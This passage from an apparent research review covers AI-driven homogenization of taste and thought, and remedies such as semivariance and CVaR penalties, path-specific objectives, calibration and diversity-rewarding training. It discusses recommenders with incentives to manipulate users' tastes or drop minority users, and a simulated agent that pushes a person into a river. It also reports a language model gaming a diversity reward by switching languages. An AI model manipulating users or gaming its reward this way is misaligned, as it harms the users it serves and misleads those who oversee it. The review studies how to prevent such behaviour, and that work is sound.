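The effects of Spotify's podcast recommendations shrank quickly once the experiment ended. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found a more lasting effect in *When ChatGPT is gone*, an experiment with 61 students. Each day for a week, the students listed unusual uses for an object and proposed new features for a product. Thirty-one of them had ChatGPT's help on days two through six, and nobody had it on the first or last day. A month later, all of them listed uses for a sponge without help.

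Students who used ChatGPT produced more creative work while they had it, but that advantage largely disappeared on the seventh day. Their ideas remained more alike than those of the other group. On the first day, average similarity was 0.35 in the ChatGPT group and 0.36 in the other group. A month later, it was 0.39 and 0.33.

This is the most direct evidence that using a model can affect people's later work, but the group was small and the follow-up after a month used only one task. The students may have remembered the kinds of uses that ChatGPT suggested. Seeing any shared set of examples, such as another student's ideas, might have had the same effect, and the experiment had no group to test that. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs in their review that the effect persists, but Dolan reports that this finding rests on a small number of studies.

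In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that similar writing could lead to similar thinking. In their account, people adopt the models' common phrases and ways of reasoning, then publish text that developers use to train later models. They also argue that earlier influences such as schools and books left people to absorb and adapt ideas, whereas a language model can do the reasoning for them. But that difference could equally limit the effect on thinking, because someone who submits a model's conventional essay without absorbing it may think exactly as before. Sourati and his coauthors accept that some standardization is useful, for example when it protects speakers of nonstandard dialects from prejudice.

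People can also resist a model's influence. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, writers accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw, and no Indian writer ended up with the first public figure that the software proposed. Even so, AI produced about half of the Indian writers' text, measured in characters.

Rewarding originality might strengthen this resistance. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) makes it possible to measure by how much, because it compares how much AI increases similarity when people are rewarded for technical quality and when they are rewarded for originality. If, for example, AI raised similarity by 0.06 with the quality reward and by 0.02 with the originality reward, rewarding originality would have offset two-thirds of the effect.

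Writers may also avoid phrases that sound like AI. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* lists certain character names, sensory clichés, intensifiers and formulaic constructions as typical signs. None of the experiments above measured whether people avoid them on purpose. If many do, software that looks for AI-written text will miss more of it. Avoiding these phrases wouldn't necessarily make people's ideas more varied, since Olmo 3's stories became more alike in content even as their wording became more varied.

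## Remedies and how they have fared in tests

Rewarding people for originality leaves a system as it is and relies on its users to resist it. Designers can also change the system by penalizing less of the variation, removing the incentive to change people, or requiring more variety in what people see.

### Changing what the penalty counts

Variance counts good surprises as well as bad ones. Semivariance is the average squared distance below the mean, with every outcome above the mean counted as zero. If a user's outcome is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the variance is 25 and the semivariance is 12.5. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 20%, and a designer who uses it tries to raise that average.

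Penalizing semivariance can still reward a system for withholding good results, because improving a good result raises the mean from which shortfalls are measured. In the earlier example, a user's first week was worth 0 or 10 points, and the system could add 4 points after a good week. Adding them gives a mean of 7 and a semivariance of 24.5, while withholding them gives 5 and 12.5. At λ = 0.2, adding scores 2.1 and withholding scores 2.5. Measuring shortfalls from a fixed target solves this. With a target of 5, the average squared shortfall is 12.5 either way, so adding the points scores higher at any λ.

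Neither measure protects a minority whose outcomes are low. In the hypothetical service with two groups, 80% of users had a mean outcome of 10 and a variance of 1, and 20% had a mean of 6 and a variance of 4. Suppose outcomes are always one standard deviation above or below the group's mean, so the majority gets 9 or 11 and the minority gets 4 or 8. The first two objectives in the table subtract a penalty from the mean at λ = 0.5, and the third is the CVaR alone.

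| What the system does | Penalty on within-person variance | Penalty on semivariance | Average of the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.4 | 7.77 | 6.0 |
| Converts the minority (cost 1.2) | 8.3 | 8.55 | 7.8 |
| Serves the minority better (cost 1.5) | 7.5 | 7.78 | 6.5 |
| Serves the minority better (cost 0.5) | 8.5 | 8.78 | 7.5 |
| Drops the minority, counting only those who stay | 9.5 | 9.75 | 9.0 |
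| Drops the minority, counting those who leave as 0 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 0 |

With semivariance or CVaR, converting the minority to the majority's behavior scores well above doing nothing, because the minority has most of the bad outcomes. CVaR even scores conversion above serving the minority better, which takes fewer resources.

Penalizing only within-person variance removes the gain from conversion, but it requires the system to recognize each user from the start. It also still rewards making each person's outcomes steadier, so it may cause individual narrowing. A designer can weaken this incentive by penalizing only shortfalls from each person's own average. Under that penalty, doing nothing scores 8.8 and conversion scores 8.55.

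Dropping the minority remains the best option under all three objectives if the score covers only the users who stay. Counting those who leave as zero reverses this, but by a much smaller margin under the within-person penalty. Someone who has left has an outcome of zero every day, which adds no within-person variance, so the departure lowers the score only by lowering the mean. A designer who leaves out the between-person term should therefore consider a separate penalty for departures.

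CVaR is also hard to estimate because it depends on rare events. With 1,000 episodes, the average of the worst 5% uses only 50. CVaR can also rank risks wrongly, as Di Castro and colleagues argue with the example of two gamblers who each have two bets left. In the worst quarter of outcomes, the gambler with $1 loses $1 and the gambler with $3 loses $2. CVaR, like variance, therefore rates the first gambler as safer, although only that gambler can go broke. Di Castro and colleagues instead base a penalty on the estimated probability of the event they want to prevent, such as bankruptcy within a certain number of bets. A service could do the same with the probability that a user leaves.

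### Removing the incentive to change people

Another approach keeps the objective but stops the system from raising its score by changing its users. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that a recommender has an incentive to control users' opinions only if the content it selects influences their opinions and their new opinions influence its score. Designers can rarely stop content from influencing opinions, but they can change the score so that it doesn't depend on the new opinions.

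Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show how to do this. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, as with people's tastes or political views. Suppose an action a leads to tastes Z(a), and the reward R depends on both. Ordinary training maximizes R(a, Z(a)). A path-specific objective instead maximizes

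R(a, Z(ā))

where ā is a default action, such as a random recommendation. The system gets credit for how well an action works given the tastes that the user would have had anyway, and no credit for changing those tastes.

For example, an ordinary recommender that plans ahead gains clicks by turning a casual viewer of football videos into an enthusiast. Training with a path-specific objective scores later videos as if the user still had only a mild interest in football, so the recommender gains nothing by increasing that interest.

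The same change reverses the result in the two-group example, even with a penalty on total variance. If the minority's behavior is delicate and would have stayed the same by default, conversion has a cost of 1.2 and no benefit. Its score at λ = 0.5 is 8 − 0.5 × 4.16, or 5.92, compared with 7.12 for doing nothing. Improving service to the minority scores 7.42, even at the higher cost. Dropping the minority still scores highest, because it doesn't depend on changing anyone's behavior.

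Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the second agent takes the short path. This agent responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but has no incentive to cause them. By contrast, Carroll and colleagues' penalty for departing from "safe shifts" in taste discourages such departures even when they are a side effect.

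They also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating users' interests as the delicate part. They tried three ways of estimating how interests would have developed by default: keeping them at their starting point, simulating random recommendations, and assuming that each user's preference for their favorite topic slowly grows. All three slowed the change in interests. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had tried, reduced the change in interests at first but increased it in the end.

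The method did not change how quickly the audience shifted toward certain types of users. Farquhar and colleagues did not want it to, because they considered it fair for a service to win loyalty by serving people well. But the audience in this simulation became more alike mainly because other types of users stopped visiting. To prevent that, a designer would have to treat visiting habits as delicate too.

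The simulated users' interests also still changed, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations had some effect, and accurate ones had more because they kept showing the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political views might be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions, but concede that stability is hard to prove.

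The method is also hard to apply to a real service, because designers need a correct account of what influences what and must measure tastes or beliefs that they can't observe directly. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't supply the estimates it needs, since no experiment shows how a person would respond to one series of videos with the tastes that a different series would have produced. Someone must also decide what counts as delicate, which is partly a moral question. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* points out that removing the incentive to change one thing achieves little if the system still has an incentive to change a proxy for it. A recommender with no incentive to change tastes, for example, might still gain by changing viewing habits, and shift tastes along with them.

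### Recommending so that tastes stay put

In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) aim to keep people's tastes unchanged. Their model represents each person's taste and each item as a direction, and people's tastes move toward items they like and away from items they dislike. Repeatedly showing one item therefore aligns everyone who starts out mildly in favor of it with that item, and turns everyone who starts out mildly against it in the opposite direction. People become more alike within each group, but the two groups end up as far apart as possible.

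The remedy is to choose a mix of items whose pulls on the user's taste cancel out. If a user's taste points to 0 degrees, the recommender can keep it there on average by showing one item at 30 degrees and another at −30 equally often. The user's liking for each item is the cosine of 30 degrees, or 0.87. If the recommender showed only the first item, the user's taste would move to 30 degrees and the liking would rise to 1, so keeping the taste in place lowers liking by about 13% here. With a wider choice of items, the recommender could use some that are closer to the user's taste and lose less.

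Dean and Morgenstern prove that this works if the catalog is rich enough and the recommender knows the user's initial taste. They also give conditions for inferring that initial taste from reactions, which is difficult because every recommendation used to learn about a taste also changes it. Their results are theoretical. As with Carroll and colleagues' penalty, a system that succeeded would also hold back changes that people might welcome.

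### Re-ranking for variety

The most common way to add variety is to reorder a finished list of recommendations. Maximal marginal relevance, which *Ranking Across Different Content Types* (2024) describes, puts the most relevant item first and then repeatedly adds the item with the highest value of

w × relevance − (1 − w) × similarity to the items already chosen

Suppose the list starts with a jazz album, and the candidates for second place are another jazz album and an opera. The second jazz album has a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.9 to the first. The opera has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1 to the first album. At w = 0.5, the second jazz album scores −0.025 and the opera scores 0.25, so the opera is placed second. At w = 0.9, the jazz album scores 0.675 and the opera scores 0.53, so the jazz album is placed second.

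With this kind of re-ranking, some recommended items are less relevant. *Entropy Guided Diversification and Preference Elicitation in Agentic Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports a test with detailed requests in which 74.4% of the top nine recommendations were relevant with re-ranking and 83.7% without it, a difference of slightly less than one relevant item per list.

People may not mind more varied recommendations. Robinson and Brown (2021), in *Quantitative User Perceptions of Music Recommendation List Diversity*, asked 92 listeners to rate personalized lists of ten songs. Some lists contained the top recommendations, and others contained the most dissimilar songs among the top 1,000. Listeners noticed the added variety. A third kind of list was also varied but left out genres that the listener rarely or never played. Listeners rated the individual songs on these lists lower than the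 top recommendations, but were at least as satisfied with the lists as a whole. Judging recommendations one at a time therefore overstates how much variety reduces satisfaction. The listeners heard 30-second previews in a single session, though, so the study doesn't show what they would have chosen to play over several months.

YouTube has tested a method based on what a person may want at the moment, such as to learn something or to have fun. Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, describe how it fills a page:

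1. A model estimates the probability of each possible intent from the person's recent behavior.
2. The system picks a video that combines high predicted quality with a good chance of meeting one of those intents.
3. It then assumes that the person did not want that video, lowers the probability of the matching intent, and picks the next one.

For example, someone might have a 55% chance of wanting to learn and a 45% chance of wanting fun, and a video of the right kind might satisfy them half the time. If a learning video is ranked first and doesn't satisfy them, then by Bayes' rule the chance that they want to learn falls to 0.275 ÷ 0.725, or 38%. The next video is then more likely to be a fun one.

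In live experiments, Wang and colleagues' method increased both the number of daily users and their enjoyment, so a company can add variety without losing users. But they were trying to serve each person's different intents, and the results don't show whether users became less alike.

### Matching each person's own range

Re-ranking by similarity pushes every user toward variety, including those who don't want it. Calibration instead gives each user the mix they have chosen in the past. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, quotes the example that started this line of research. Someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films should get a list with about 70% romance and 30% action. A recommender that fills each place with the film the user is most likely to choose may offer only romance.

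Most methods choose a shorter list from the top 100 or so recommendations, balancing relevance against how far the list's genre mix is from the user's. A common measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p ln(p/q) over all genres, where p is a genre's share of the user's history and q is its share of the list. For the user above, the divergence is 0.15 if the list is 90% romance, 0.03 at 80% and 0 at 70%.

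Calibration can also be the best way to please the user. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) assumes that a person watches only the best film on the list in the genre they want that evening. The values of films in that genre follow an exponential distribution, and all other films are worth nothing. If the average value is 1, the best of n suitable films is worth 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n on average. Suppose the person has a 70% chance of wanting romance and a 30% chance of wanting action. Ten romance films give 0.7 × 2.93, or 2.05. Seven romance and three action films give 0.7 × 2.59 + 0.3 × 1.83, or about 2.37, the highest value for any mix of ten. The mixed list looks worse only if the score assumes the person will watch all ten films.

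Calibration also preserves differences between people. In the earlier music example, a calibrated agent would keep Ana and Ben at their own shares of jazz and opera, so the variance within each person and between them would not change.

Calibration's main weakness is that it uses a person's past interests as the target. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach warn that old interests may no longer matter, and that calibration can reduce variety for someone with a narrow history. If an earlier recommender caused that narrow history, calibration will preserve it. Correcting the data for the recommender's own influence, as Krauth and colleagues did, would help only if the data contain enough choices that the recommender did not steer.

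### Guaranteeing variety when tastes adapt

In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2022) study a recommender that must maximize its reward while keeping the entropy of each user's choices above a set minimum. In each round, it offers a short menu and the user picks one item, with probabilities that depend on all their past choices.

Agarwal and Brown's algorithm begins by offering menus that keep the user's history close to an even mix of items, and uses small departures from that mix to learn how the user's tastes respond. It then chooses menus to maximize reward within the entropy limit. They prove that its total shortfall in reward after T rounds, compared with the best varied mix it could bring about from any history, grows roughly as T^(3/4). The shortfall per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as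 many rounds.

They also prove that without such limits on the goal, in some cases no algorithm can reliably come close to the best fixed way of choosing menus, even if it knows exactly how the user's tastes change. This is because earning the most later may require an early commitment that can't be undone. Requiring variety makes it easier to earn a high reward over time because it keeps the recommender out of "rabbit holes" that would be hard to leave.

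The proof depends on strong assumptions. Users must always have some chance of picking any item on a menu, and their behavior after any history must be predictable from their behavior near an even mix. Agarwal and Brown note that common kinds of neural network don't satisfy the second condition. They did not test the algorithm on real people.

An entropy minimum also protects variety within each person's choices, not differences between people. With four items, the highest possible entropy is 1.39, and a user reaches it only by choosing all four equally often. A minimum set that high would give everyone the same mix of choices. A lower minimum leaves room for differences but still rules out the narrowest tastes.

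### What happened when services added variety

*The effects of diversity in algorithmic recommendations on digital content consumption* (Chen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) reports a large randomized experiment on a music-streaming service. Some users got video recommendations from the standard algorithm and others from a version that recommended more varied content. Across all users, the second version did not make consumption more varied, and it slightly reduced the number of days on which people clicked on recommendations.

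The result was better among active users, who account for most of the usage. For them, a 1% increase in the variety of recommendations led to a 0.55% increase in the variety of what they consumed, with no loss in total consumption. The increase was associated with more accurate predictions of their tastes. One explanation is that a recommender needs fairly accurate estimates of someone's tastes to find unfamiliar content they will like. If so, added variety works least well for people with little recorded data, whose estimated tastes lean most toward the average. These figures again measure variety within each person's consumption.

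The sleep-reminder experiment by Luo and colleagues shows why the effects of adding variety may outlast the intervention, though it did not test added variety itself. The platform slightly raised the scores of reminder videos late at night, and stopped for each user once one had appeared in their feed. Only 18.5% of the treatment group got a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Yet the recommender learned enough from their responses for the effects to last for weeks. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such interventions to discover tastes that their recommenders have missed.

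A brief boost for unfamiliar genres might therefore help people with unusual tastes long after it ends. It could also backfire, as the sleep reminders did. A test that stops when the boost ends would miss both effects.

### Training language models to give different answers

Language models can lose variety in post-training because the reward depends only on how good each answer is. Darling, a method introduced in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also rewards answers for being different. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a separate classifier groups those that mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it.

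Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming. Two rely on the double meaning of "bug" and have a quality of 0.9, while the other two differ from all the rest and have a quality of 0.7. Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three, so its reward is 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. The other two jokes keep their full 0.7. Because quality is multiplied by difference, an answer with a quality of zero gets no reward, however different it is.

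Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The table compares the original models with versions trained for quality alone and versions trained with Darling. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge model chose the tested model's answer over a reference answer.

| Model | Win rate | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, original | 31.9% | 5.28 |
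| Smaller model, quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Smaller model, Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Larger model, original | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Larger model, quality only | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Larger model, Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Darling improved quality more than training for quality alone did, while preserving or increasing the original variety. It also helped in mathematics, where automatic checks replace the judge. A small Qwen model trained with Darling solved 26.9% of competition problems on a single try and 61.0% within 128 tries, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% with quality-only training. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model exploring more approaches during training.

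Li and colleagues got part of the gain in variety by leaving out a step of standard training. That step divides the differences in reward between answers by their standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences. With it restored, Darling's smaller model gave only 3.35 distinct answers. But removing the step without rewarding variety raised the number only from 2.08 to 2.28, so most of the improvement depended on the reward for variety.

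Darling may also have made the smaller model worse on a set of hard prompts. Its win rate was 31.1% with Darling and 33.9% with quality-only training, although the margins of error overlap. The results also depend on how diversity is measured. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead of different meanings, the model learned to earn points on mathematics problems by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

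Users who can't retrain a model can ask it for several answers at once. In the earlier example of typicality bias, two users had a 64% chance of getting the same answer out of three equally good ones. If the model listed all three and each user picked one at random, the chance would fall to 33%. The list wouldn't help if both users took the first answer. Users can also ask the model to adopt different personas, avoid its earlier answers or simply "be diverse". Li and colleagues cite two evaluations of such prompts, which found that the added variety often comes with lower quality.

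None of these tests measured what people do with the answers. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, giving writers access to up to five AI ideas instead of one made little difference to how similar their stories were. But those ideas all came from a model without this kind of training, so we don't know whether writers would differ more if they used a model trained with a method like Darling.

### An audit of whether people become more alike

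Any of these remedies could work in a simulation and fail with real people, so a company needs a way to check. An audit of a system with a variance penalty could have four steps:

1. Record each person's outcomes for several weeks before anything changes.
2. Randomly assign people to the system with the penalty, the same system with λ set to zero, or an older version that no longer changes.
3. Estimate the within-person and between-person variance in each group while the system runs, and record who leaves.
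4. Switch the penalty off, give every group recommendations from one algorithm that did not learn from the experiment, and keep measuring.

The Netflix experiment that Aridor and colleagues analyzed is a model for the frozen group. Netflix calls it a "cumulative holdback" because it measures the combined effect of many improvements. A group with no recommendations at all would be more informative about the system as a whole, but it would cost more, since recommendations lead to 80% of the hours people watch on Netflix.

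Short records exaggerate the differences between people. To correct for this, the auditor should take the variance of people's measured averages and subtract the within-person variance divided by the number of days. Suppose there are two groups, with four days of data for each person. In the group without the penalty, the within-person variance is 8 and the measured averages have a variance of 11. With the penalty, the figures are 2 and 9.5. The corrected between-person variance is 9 in both groups, so the measured averages vary less under the penalty only because each person is steadier.

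Departures can create the same false impression. If the minority in the two-group example left, the between-person variance among the remaining users would be 0 instead of 2.56, although nobody had changed. The auditor can detect this by using records from before the experiment to calculate the initial variance among the people who stayed. Here it was already 0, so the whole fall comes from departures. If it had been 2.56, the people who stayed would have become more alike.

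Detecting a small difference in variance requires large groups. If people's averages follow a bell curve, the estimated difference in variance between two groups of n people each has a standard error of about 2/√n, as a fraction of the variance. For a 10% difference to be twice the standard error, each group needs about 1,600 people. For a 1% difference, each needs about 160,000. For songs, films or texts, the auditor would measure each person's variety with entropy and the likeness between people with pairwise similarity, and the required group sizes would differ.

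The groups can also affect one another. If the recommender learns from everyone, people in the comparison group will get recommendations shaped by the others' choices, which hides part of the effect. A company can prevent this by giving each group its own training data and its own share of creators, but each group then has less to choose from. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) measured the effect of a smaller selection on a working platform by comparing groups of viewers who differed only in how many creators' new posts they could see. Viewers with fewer creators engaged less with new posts. The number of posts watched to the end fell most, while brief views barely changed. An auditor should therefore give all groups equally large catalogs, or the effect of a smaller selection may be mistaken for an effect of the penalty.

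The last step separates a change in people's choices from a change in their tastes. Suppose the corrected between-person variance is 9 in the comparison group and 6 in the penalty group while the system runs, and 9 and 8 two months after the penalty ends. The gap has shrunk from 3 to 1, so two-thirds of the effect depended on the system. The remaining third is evidence of a lasting change in people, provided the auditor has kept track of those who left.
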